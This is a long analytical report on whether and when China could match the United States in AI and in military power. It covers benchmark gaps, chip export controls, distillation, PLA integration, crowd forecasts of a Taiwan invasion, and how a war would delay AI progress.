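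Comparisons of test scores suggest a faster change. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found Chinese models trailing US models by 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

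A small gap in test scores can mean a large difference in error rates, especially on tests where the best models get nearly everything right. If an American model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and a Chinese one 94 per cent, the Chinese model scores about 3 per cent lower but makes twice as many mistakes.

How far China appears to trail also depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But when the British and American governments tested its hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an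 average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The hacking test is the most relevant of these to a military forecast. The gap matters much less for routine staff work. Kahl judged in January that the best Chinese and American models were already almost equally good at summarising and translating documents.

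The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays at seven months. If American models now improve twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, they gain as much in seven months as they used to in 14.

### Computing power and export controls

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, according to Kahl's figures from January 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

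American policy on this gap has changed direction more than once. The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese customers renting AI chips in other countries.

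A data centre abroad now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this requirement as a way to stop companies getting around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters need licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

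The rule took effect on 19 November, so its effects are not yet visible in any model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A headline on Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

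Chinese companies are also learning to do more with fewer chips. In November Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, released a model with 750 billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

Chip controls restrict the training of new models more than their military use. Sorting satellite images with AI takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a leading model. If the controls work, the PLA will have weaker models than it otherwise would, but it will probably still have enough chips to run them.

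### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 example in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, an expensive American model that had to answer each question only once. The researchers translated the answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used these to improve an Alibaba model.

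American officials believe that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that outputs from leading models are a useful starting point for training a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

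Z.AI's recent delay is some evidence that distillation matters. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter said better American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the delay. The new chip rule came too late to have caused much of it, though the same person thought the rule could push the release into 2027. One delayed model isn't enough to determine how much the whole industry's progress depends on distillation.

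Distillation helps a country catch up more than overtake, because the best model it can learn from is the one it is trying to beat. A 2026 post by tilmanr and Schaeffer, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separates homegrown Chinese capability from capability that depends on American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies slowed down, progress in the dependent kind would slow too. China would close a seven-month gap in seven months of an American pause only if it could keep up its present pace on its own.

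Armed forces can benefit from other countries' models more directly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported in July that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to develop military AI. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) points out that rivals don't need to break into the Pentagon's networks if they can query public versions of the models it relies on.

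The PLA does not need to query an American company to use an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot on Meta's freely available Llama. The PLA can now build on stronger Chinese models in the same way and run them on networks with no connection to the internet. How long the PLA takes to adopt new models may therefore matter much more than the few months it takes Chinese developers to match an American release.

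### What the PLA plans and how far it has got

In 2017 Xi Jinping set the PLA the goals of basically completing its modernisation by 2035 and becoming a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. Chinese leaders later added a goal for 2027. These are targets rather than forecasts, and China has not published criteria for judging whether it has met any of them. Western analysts usually take "world-class" to mean at least equal to the American military. The government's civilian AI plan, also from 2017, aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

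The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe AI as central to the PLA's plans for intelligentized warfare, with uses such as unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and help with decisions. The December 2025 report found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. These findings do not establish how well Chinese units use AI.

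Purchasing records give a better idea of the scale of the effort. In 2021 CSET researchers examined more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the PLA was spending over $1.6 billion a year on AI. They thought American spending was similar. A later CSET study found nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so their counts can't be compared to measure growth. Many military contracts are also secret.

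Some reported results are impressive but come only from simulations. In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. The speed does not show whether the scenarios resembled a real battle or whether a Chinese general would act on the results.

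The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It therefore has no recent combat data of its own for training AI, and its officers have never had to decide under fire whether to trust a machine. American forces have used AI to choose targets in a war against Iran. Pakistan's use of Chinese fighters against India in 2025 probably gave Chinese engineers useful data, but learning from other countries' wars does not give PLA commanders practice in command.

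Politics may also slow the PLA down. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that the PLA puts loyalty to the Communist Party ahead of combat readiness. In January 2026 China announced an investigation into General Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's most senior officer and one of the few with combat experience. AI that lets junior officers act faster is less useful if they are afraid to act without permission. The PLA might instead use AI to tighten central control, which could work well in a planned missile attack but badly once communications fail.

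The American lead in integration is not secure either. In July 2026 the US Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Within a month the contractors heard they could ignore the order for now. Meanwhile, senior officials at the National Security Agency argued they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems.

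### Drones and robots in quantity

China leads in manufacturing as clearly as the United States leads in computing power. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total and almost nine times the roughly 34,000 installed in the United States. Chinese companies also dominate the market for many small-drone parts, which American military drone programmes have to avoid.

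The PLA does not publish how many drones it has, so these figures measure what China could build rather than what its forces use. Factories that make camera drones could switch to simple attack drones fairly quickly, as Ukraine's industry has shown, but they could not easily make long-range drones that keep working under heavy jamming. Small quadcopters cannot cross the Taiwan Strait. China's lead is therefore probably largest in the cheapest weapons, which matter most where opposing forces are close together.

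### How did earlier predictions of Chinese parity turn out?

Around 2017 to 2021, several forecasters wrongly said that China had already caught up with the United States or soon would. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some made the opposite mistake of thinking China was years behind.

| Prediction | Made in | What it said | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa Kania, *Battlefield Singularity* | 2017 | China had become a peer in AI and might overtake the United States | Too early for the best models, but right that China would be a close rival |
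| Allison, Klyman and colleagues, *The Great Tech Rivalry* | 2021 | China was already a full peer in AI and could lead in several technologies within a decade | Overstated for leading models; the decade runs to 2031 |
| Nicolas Chaillan, former US Air Force software chief | 2021 | The United States had no fighting chance in 15 to 20 years, and the contest was already over | Wrong that it was over; the rest falls due from 2036 |
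| Toner, Xiao and Ding, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* | 2023 | Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind | Too pessimistic: Epoch AI's largest gap since 2023 is 14 months |

Kania's study for the think tank CNAS is the most useful for military forecasting because it examined what Chinese officers were writing. The phrase "battlefield singularity", which Scharre also uses, comes from Chinese military thinkers. Kania gave no date for parity, so there is no predicted year to check.

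The report by Allison and his co-authors, from Harvard's Belfer Center, shows why the optimists about China went wrong. In 2021 it was reasonable to give a lot of weight to research papers, data and uses such as face recognition, and China did well on all of them. Large language models then made computing power, China's weakest area, much more important. The pessimists of 2023 in turn underestimated how far skilled engineers could get with fewer chips.

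The 2026 warnings from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, are harder to score. In August he said that if the United States does not lead in AI, its military and economic superiority will be at risk. A Russian state media report, Aleshin's *В Пентагоне признали, что Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке* (2026), is headlined as a Pentagon admission that China could overtake the United States, but Michael's quoted words are conditional and give neither a date nor a probability.

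### What Chinese analysts think

Chinese experts are often more cautious than American officials about China's prospects. According to the newsletter TheWhiteBox, the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models said in early 2026 that the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic over the next three to five years was "20% or less". The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

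Chinese defence writers worry about whether the PLA can integrate AI. For a 2024 CSET report, Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI. Their writers doubted whether the PLA had good enough data, sensors and networks, and whether it could test AI properly or trust it in combat. For years, PLA publications have also carried complaints about the "five incapables", which include commanders' inability to judge a situation or deal with surprises.

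Like American officials, these writers have incentives to slant their assessments. A Chinese officer who wants money for better networks has a reason to stress how poor the present ones are, while state media have a reason to stress China's strengths. China Daily's 3 per cent gap and the Qwen developer's 20 per cent chance could still both be right, because a company can stay close behind a leader for years without passing it.

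### When each layer could change hands

For models, the answer depends almost entirely on the two countries' relative speeds. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind in December 2026:

months until China draws level = 7 ÷ (Chinese speed ÷ American speed − 1)

If Chinese models improve 10 per cent faster than American ones, they draw level after 70 months, in October 2032. They draw level in April 2029 if they improve 25 per cent faster, and in February 2028 if they improve 50 per cent faster. They never catch up if both countries' models improve at the same rate. If Chinese models improve only half as fast, because AI speeds up American research more than Chinese research, China's lag grows to 13 months within a year.

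The record from 2023 to 2025 best fits the two countries advancing at equal speeds, and the new limits on chips and distillation make it less likely that China will sustain a faster pace. A lasting Chinese lead in models before 2030 is therefore improbable, though a brief lead on a public leaderboard is much more likely. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* considers that possibility and cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap has effectively closed. A few weeks at the top of a leaderboard would hardly affect the military balance.

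China would probably take longer to catch up in computing power. If American computing power doubles every year from January 2026 and China's grows 2.5-fold, China would take almost nine years to close a sevenfold gap. If China's triples every year, it would take almost five. China would need its own factories to make far better chips in far larger numbers, or the United States would have to drop its export controls. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. That could happen well before the two countries have equal computing power.

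| Layer | Ahead in late 2026 | When the lead could change | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, by roughly 4 to 9 months | 2028 to 2032, or never | Chinese models improve 10 to 50% faster for years |
| Computing power | United States, about sevenfold | Around 2030 to 2034 | China's computing power grows 25 to 50% faster each year |
| Military data and integration | Probably the United States | Early to mid-2030s | The PLA meets its 2035 goal while American adoption stalls |
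| Mass production of drones and robots | China in civilian industry, probably also in military potential | Already happened | To keep the lead in war, China must turn civilian factories into military suppliers |

The date for integration is the least certain, because it rests mainly on the PLA's own target. Integration is also the layer where China could gain most without better technology, since faster adoption by the PLA could cancel the American lead in models. China could have the stronger force in a particular war without leading in models or chips, but it would need models good enough for that war, many more machines, and officers who know how to use them.

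## What do prediction markets and forecasting tournaments say?

No major forecasting platform appears to have a question on when AI will shift the military balance between the United States and China. Crowds have estimated the chance of a war over Taiwan, and their forecasts imply a roughly 2 to 11 per cent chance of an invasion each year. A few small crowds have also forecast narrow military uses of AI. Crowds have been good at forecasting political events up to about a year away, but they have almost no record on changes that could take decades.

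### How a crowd forecast is made and scored

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open run aggregated polls, in which each person states a probability and the platform combines the answers. In a prediction market, people trade shares. A "Yes" share on Polymarket pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 13 cents corresponds to a probability of about 13 per cent. Manifold runs similar markets with play money.

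A market gives the most weight to the traders who stake the most money, which helps if confident traders also know more. But some traders are buying insurance rather than forecasting. A company with a factory in Taiwan, for example, might knowingly pay more for "Yes" shares than they are worth.

Polls usually rate forecasters by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020), a crowd of 136 people put the chance at 5 per cent. China did not invade, so the crowd's score was:

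(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

If China had invaded, the score would have been (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

Over many questions, this rule rewards people for saying what they believe. If a type of event happens 5 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 5 per cent will average a score of 0.0475, while one who says 20 per cent will average a worse score of 0.07. The result on a single question can be misleading. For example, anyone who had said there was no chance of an invasion by May 2021 would have beaten the crowd.

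Questions about rare events show little about who is good at forecasting them. In late 2024, 82 people answered the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about Taiwan, *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024), which covered the next six months. The final crowd forecast was 0 per cent, and the most accurate forecaster's score was 0.0002 better than the crowd's.

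### The odds on Taiwan

Each platform defines the event differently. Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* pays out if China begins an offensive to take control of any part of Taiwan's territory, including inhabited outlying islands such as Kinmen, a few kilometres from the Chinese coast. RAND's question covered only the main island, but would have counted a blockade or a single missile hit as well as an invasion. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes the December 2025 forecast on the same question.

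Metaculus's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) uses the stricter criterion of a full-scale invasion. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* resolves the same way as that question. A smaller Manifold market, *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*, requires a large, sustained operation and excludes blockades.

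Good Judgment Open has asked about smaller events. *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) would have resolved yes after a clash that killed two people. *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) concerns a landing on the Pratas Islands, a remote Taiwanese outpost, and an accusation is enough for it to resolve yes.

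The table's last column converts each forecast into the constant yearly risk that would give the same total. The price for the end of 2027 comes from Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks Polymarket.

| Platform | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack, main island only | 1 June 2026 | 1% | 2% |
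| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | "By 2028" | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | 3% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | 12% |
| Polymarket | May 2026 | Offensive to control any inhabited part | End of 2026 | 7% | 11% |
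| Polymarket | July 2026 | Invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Invasion, blockades excluded | Before 2027 | 7% | 11% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Good Judgment Open | March 2026 | Taiwan alleges a landing on the Pratas Islands | Before 2027 | 23% | 28% |

Most of the difference between RAND's 1 per cent and Manifold's 32 per cent comes from the deadlines. RAND's question covered six months and Manifold's more than three and a half years. A deadline can also move by a year depending on how "by" is read. In November 2025 the Metaculus forecast for an invasion "by 2026" was 0.4 per cent, which makes sense if the deadline was 1 January 2026, only weeks away. In the table, "by 2028" therefore means before 1 January 2028.

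The wording of the questions explains some of the remaining difference. An attack on Kinmen alone could pay out on Polymarket but would not count as a full-scale invasion on Metaculus, so Polymarket's price should be higher than the Metaculus forecast. The accusation about the Pratas Islands is the most likely event in the table because it could happen without any fighting.

But wording cannot explain why RAND's figure is so low, because RAND's question counted a blockade, and the Metaculus blockade forecast is equivalent to about 6 per cent every six months. Either forecasters on the two platforms disagreed, or the 90 people who answered the blockade question had a much looser idea of what a blockade is.

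Interest rates can also push up the price of a "Yes" share. In July 2026, a "No" share cost 87 cents and would pay a dollar 17 months later if China did not invade by the end of 2027. If savings elsewhere paid 4 per cent a year and the platform paid no interest on money tied up in shares, even a trader certain that China would not invade would pay no more than about 95 cents. The "Yes" price could therefore stay at 5 cents when everyone thought an invasion impossible. After the same adjustment, a "Yes" price of 13 cents is consistent with a probability of 8 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year, which is close to the Metaculus rate.

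Some of the markets are also thinly traded, so a few people can move the price. Only 24 people had traded in Manifold's market for 2027. Polymarket's contract for the end of 2027 traded $16,400 in a day, and Orrery warned against reading much into the contract's latest one-point move. The contract for the end of 2026 was much busier, with 33,872 traders and $25.4 million of trading by April, according to Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*.

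None of these questions is about a war between the United States and China, because the United States might not fight for Taiwan. If there were an even chance that it would, the 10 per cent Metaculus forecast would imply a 5 per cent chance of such a war over Taiwan by the start of 2028. *Welcome to 2036*, a late-2025 Atlantic Council survey, found that 40 per cent of strategists and foresight experts expected another world war within ten years. That is the share who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 per cent, none would have "expected" one.

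### Questions about military AI

The most direct question about AI weapons comes from Metaculus (2025), which asked when any G20 member would first put into service lethal AI weapons that work without a person "in the loop". The median answer was May 2031, though only 17 people took part. They put a 50 per cent chance on a date between April 2029 and July 2037, and 7.4 per cent on a date after January 2050.

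A forecaster could also argue that the event has already happened, since warships have had automatic defences for decades. That depends on whether such defences count as "AI" and whether a sailor who can switch them off counts as "in the loop".

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) avoided that argument by asking whether the military would publicly admit that such a drone had identified and attacked a person. But the answer then depended on what the Pentagon chose to disclose as well as on what its drones did. The platform suspended the question without scoring it.

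Two projects used hand-picked forecasters. In one, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (September 2022), professional forecasters from Metaculus studied AI in nuclear command systems and measures to build confidence between the United States and China.

IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* asked whether a project led by the US government would build and acquire a level of advanced AI that the study calls AIR-10. Forecasters put the chance at 28 per cent on average and subject experts at 40 per cent. If such a project succeeded, participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying that by 34 per cent, the midpoint of the two groups' estimates, gives about a 16 per cent chance of a successful project under military or intelligence control. These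 estimates help predict who would own powerful AI, but they don't measure whether it would win a war.

### Specialists and generalists

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the largest studies comparing AI specialists with superforecasters, generalists who were unusually accurate in past tournaments. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

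The panel's early surveys were about work, science, energy, medicine and business. A later one covered security and geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that included questions on authoritarianism and on whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. For many questions, the panel gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. The same method would suit forecasts of the military balance, because it separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what armed forces would do with it.

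*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so adding more experts would not eliminate the uncertainty.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more widely in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 20 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent and AI specialists gave 3 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

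*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) looks at a similar split over biological catastrophes, where the median superforecaster's estimate fell at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' estimates. It favors the superforecasters' estimates, partly because people who gave lower estimates were better at predicting what others in the tournament would say. This method can score forecasts about 2100 before then, but it rewards knowledge of other forecasters and might have little to do with knowledge of pandemics.

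In the first results on AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent.

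### How much to trust a crowd

The best evidence for crowd forecasting comes from a four-year tournament that IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked the top 2 per cent of their volunteers and put them in teams. These teams won easily and beat even professional intelligence analysts. Most of the questions were about events less than a year away.

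Long-range tests are much rarer because someone has to record the forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. They chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Military AI is changing quickly, so it is probably harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation or border changes.

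Prices in long-range markets can also overstate probabilities. At 4 per cent interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2040 is worth about 58 cents in December 2026. A "Yes" price of 42 cents for an event in 2040 could therefore persist even if every trader were sure it would not happen, because buying "No" at 58 cents would earn about the same as interest.

Inside information improves some market prices, but only just before an attack. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large Polymarket bets on unlikely military events won 52 per cent of the time, which suggests that some of the bettors had seen classified plans. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a jump in bets on war about an hour before the American strikes began. Such information can't improve long-range forecasts, because officials can leak the date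 of an attack but don't know who would win a war in 2040.

AI models have become accurate enough to contribute to crowd forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models had better Brier scores than the general crowd on Metaculus but did worse than a group of expert forecasters. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI forecasts of world events were about as accurate as those of experts.

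The human baseline comes from a small sample. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares models with people, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions from a set of 200, and each question received about eight answers on average.

An AI forecaster can update thousands of linked forecasts every day, which no group of volunteers would do. For example, it could estimate the chance of a blockade under a hundred combinations of drone production and chip supply. But *LEAP* (2026), a paper on an AI forecasting method that shares only its acronym with the expert panel, found that accuracy fell as the gap between the evidence and the outcome grew. The method beat a simpler one by more when that gap was longer, partly because its forecasts were more cautious. Nobody can yet check an AI's forecast for 2045 either, and testing an AI on old questions is unreliable if it learned the answers in training.

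### A question about the balance that someone could answer

The existing questions about Taiwan can be combined into a crude forecast of the balance. If there is a 32 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 13 per cent chance that China will control half the island by then, an invasion would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. This assumes that China could take the island only by invading it. The result is also very sensitive to the chance of invasion, and lowering that to 20 per cent would raise the success rate to 65 per cent. China is more likely to invade when it expects to win, so the estimate applies to wars China would choose to start rather than to a war on a preset date.

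A change in that ratio also wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Showing that would require comparing the same war with and without AI, using forces whose real abilities are partly secret. CSET's forecasting project Foretell, which later became RAND's platform, tried to make such large questions manageable. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) linked scenarios to trends that a crowd could forecast. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), these trends included the level of trade between the United States and China and the size of Pentagon AI grants. Forecasts of such trends are easy to score, but someone still has to judge how much a grant matters to a war.

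A more direct question would be: "Will AI have changed the likely outcome of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2035?" It could have these terms:

- **War:** China tries to capture Taipei, starting on 1 January 2035, and the United States fights for Taiwan. China wins if it holds the city 90 days after its first landing.
- **Measure:** Analysts run a computer simulation 100 times with the AI that both sides have in service, and 100 times with all military AI on both sides held at its December 2026 level. The answer is "Yes" if China's share of wins differs by at least 25 percentage points, in either direction.
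- **Judge:** Research institutes in the United States, Japan and Australia appoint a panel of seven analysts in 2027. The panel publishes its method by the end of 2028 and its result by 31 December 2035. At least five members must approve the estimates of both forces, or the question is void.

If AI made no difference, a gap of 25 points would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. An error in the simulation is a much greater danger, because all 200 runs would repeat it. The panel would also have to guess at secret weapons, and might miss the most important ones.

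Asking the same question for 2030 and 2040 would give a rough forecast of when the shift will happen. A poll would work better than a market, because interest distorts market prices over such a long period. The organisers would also need an archive that can outlast the platform. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, had closed by August 2026, after scoring 298 questions in seven seasons.

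## How do fears of a Taiwan war in 2027 interact with AI forecasts?

A war over Taiwan could delay advanced AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips. Expectations about AI could also bring a war forward, if leaders in Beijing or Washington thought AI was about to shift the military balance against them. In late 2026 American officials thought China was unlikely to invade before 2028, and neither government showed public signs of planning a war because of AI. But AI forecasts usually leave out the risk of an invasion, which isn't negligible. If that risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance of an invasion is about one in ten before an AI milestone due at the end of 2028, and about one in four before one due at the end of 2032.

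### Where the 2027 date comes from

The PLA turns 100 in 2027, and Xi Jinping has set it a goal for the centenary. The year became famous in Washington on 9 March 2021, when a senator asked Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, about the timeline for a possible conflict. Davidson replied that he worried China was bringing forward its ambition to supplant the United States. He said the threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He gave no probability and did not say that China had chosen a date. The six years to March 2027 became known as the "Davidson window".

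In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Many people took this to mean that China planned to invade in 2027. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power treats 2027 as a deadline for capability. According to an extract in Small Wars Journal, China expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) divides the goal into three abilities: winning a war over Taiwan at acceptable cost even if the United States fights, deterring or limiting American intervention, and keeping American allies from joining in or opening other fronts. Erickson calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint" because the PLA has further goals for 2035 and 2049.

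In the latest formal American judgement, from March 2026, the intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (reported in Taipei Times, 2026). Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Intelligence* that this contradicts the common reading of Burns's statement. The statement itself is still consistent with the agencies' judgement, since an army can be ready for a war that its leaders have no plan to start.

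By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on four anonymous sources, two of them serving officials. They gave two main reasons. Purges have disrupted the PLA and cut a military commission from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. China also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the election doesn't produce one.

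American forces still use 2027 for planning. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific and was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021, said in October that 2027 remained his deadline for being prepared and was not a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

Some analysts think the official judgement is too reassuring. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the public version covers only an invasion, when China has other options. The Pentagon's report considers three: pressure short of war, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a blockade. CNAS's *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) warns against assuming that the PLA is incapable of an invasion, since it has spent years adapting civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles. The blockade is the most important omission for AI forecasts because it could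 stop the supply of chips without a landing.

### How long would a war delay AI?

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that run AI models. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, builds the chips that Nvidia and others design. Damage to Taiwan's factories would immediately disrupt industries from aerospace to health care, according to Vision of Humanity. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company was spending about $150 billion a year in Taiwan by 2026, at least ten times as much as five years earlier, according to the Taipei Times.

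A loss of Taiwanese chips would hurt AI companies quickly because they have few to spare. TSMC's chief executive has said that a shortage of chips, rather than of electricity, limits the construction of AI data centres, according to Stratechery. A war would also damage the economies that pay for the data centres. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would shrink American output by 6.6 per cent in its first year and Chinese output by 11 per cent.

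Estimates of how long chip production would take to recover from a war differ widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other chipmakers take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The short estimate is plausible if factories in other countries can still get machines, materials and engineers. The long one is plausible only if the war also breaks the supply chain for chipmaking equipment.

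Even a short halt would leave the world with much less computing power. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that world chip output grows 2.25-fold a year and the share used for AI grows 1.5-fold, so AI chip output grows almost 3.4-fold. If computing power grew at that rate and then stopped growing for 20 months, the world would have about an eighth of what it would have had without the halt.

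The delay to AI would be shorter than the halt, because existing chips would keep running and researchers would keep improving their methods. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more chips and half from better methods. If the number of chips stayed fixed for 20 months, AI would make ten months of progress, and any later milestone would arrive ten months late. A 15-year halt could cause a delay of as much as seven and a half years.

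Both figures are probably too low, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. If progress in methods also stopped, the delay would be as long as the halt. But some production would continue outside Taiwan. A 20-month halt therefore implies a delay of roughly one to two years, about as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland each changed their forecasts in a single update.

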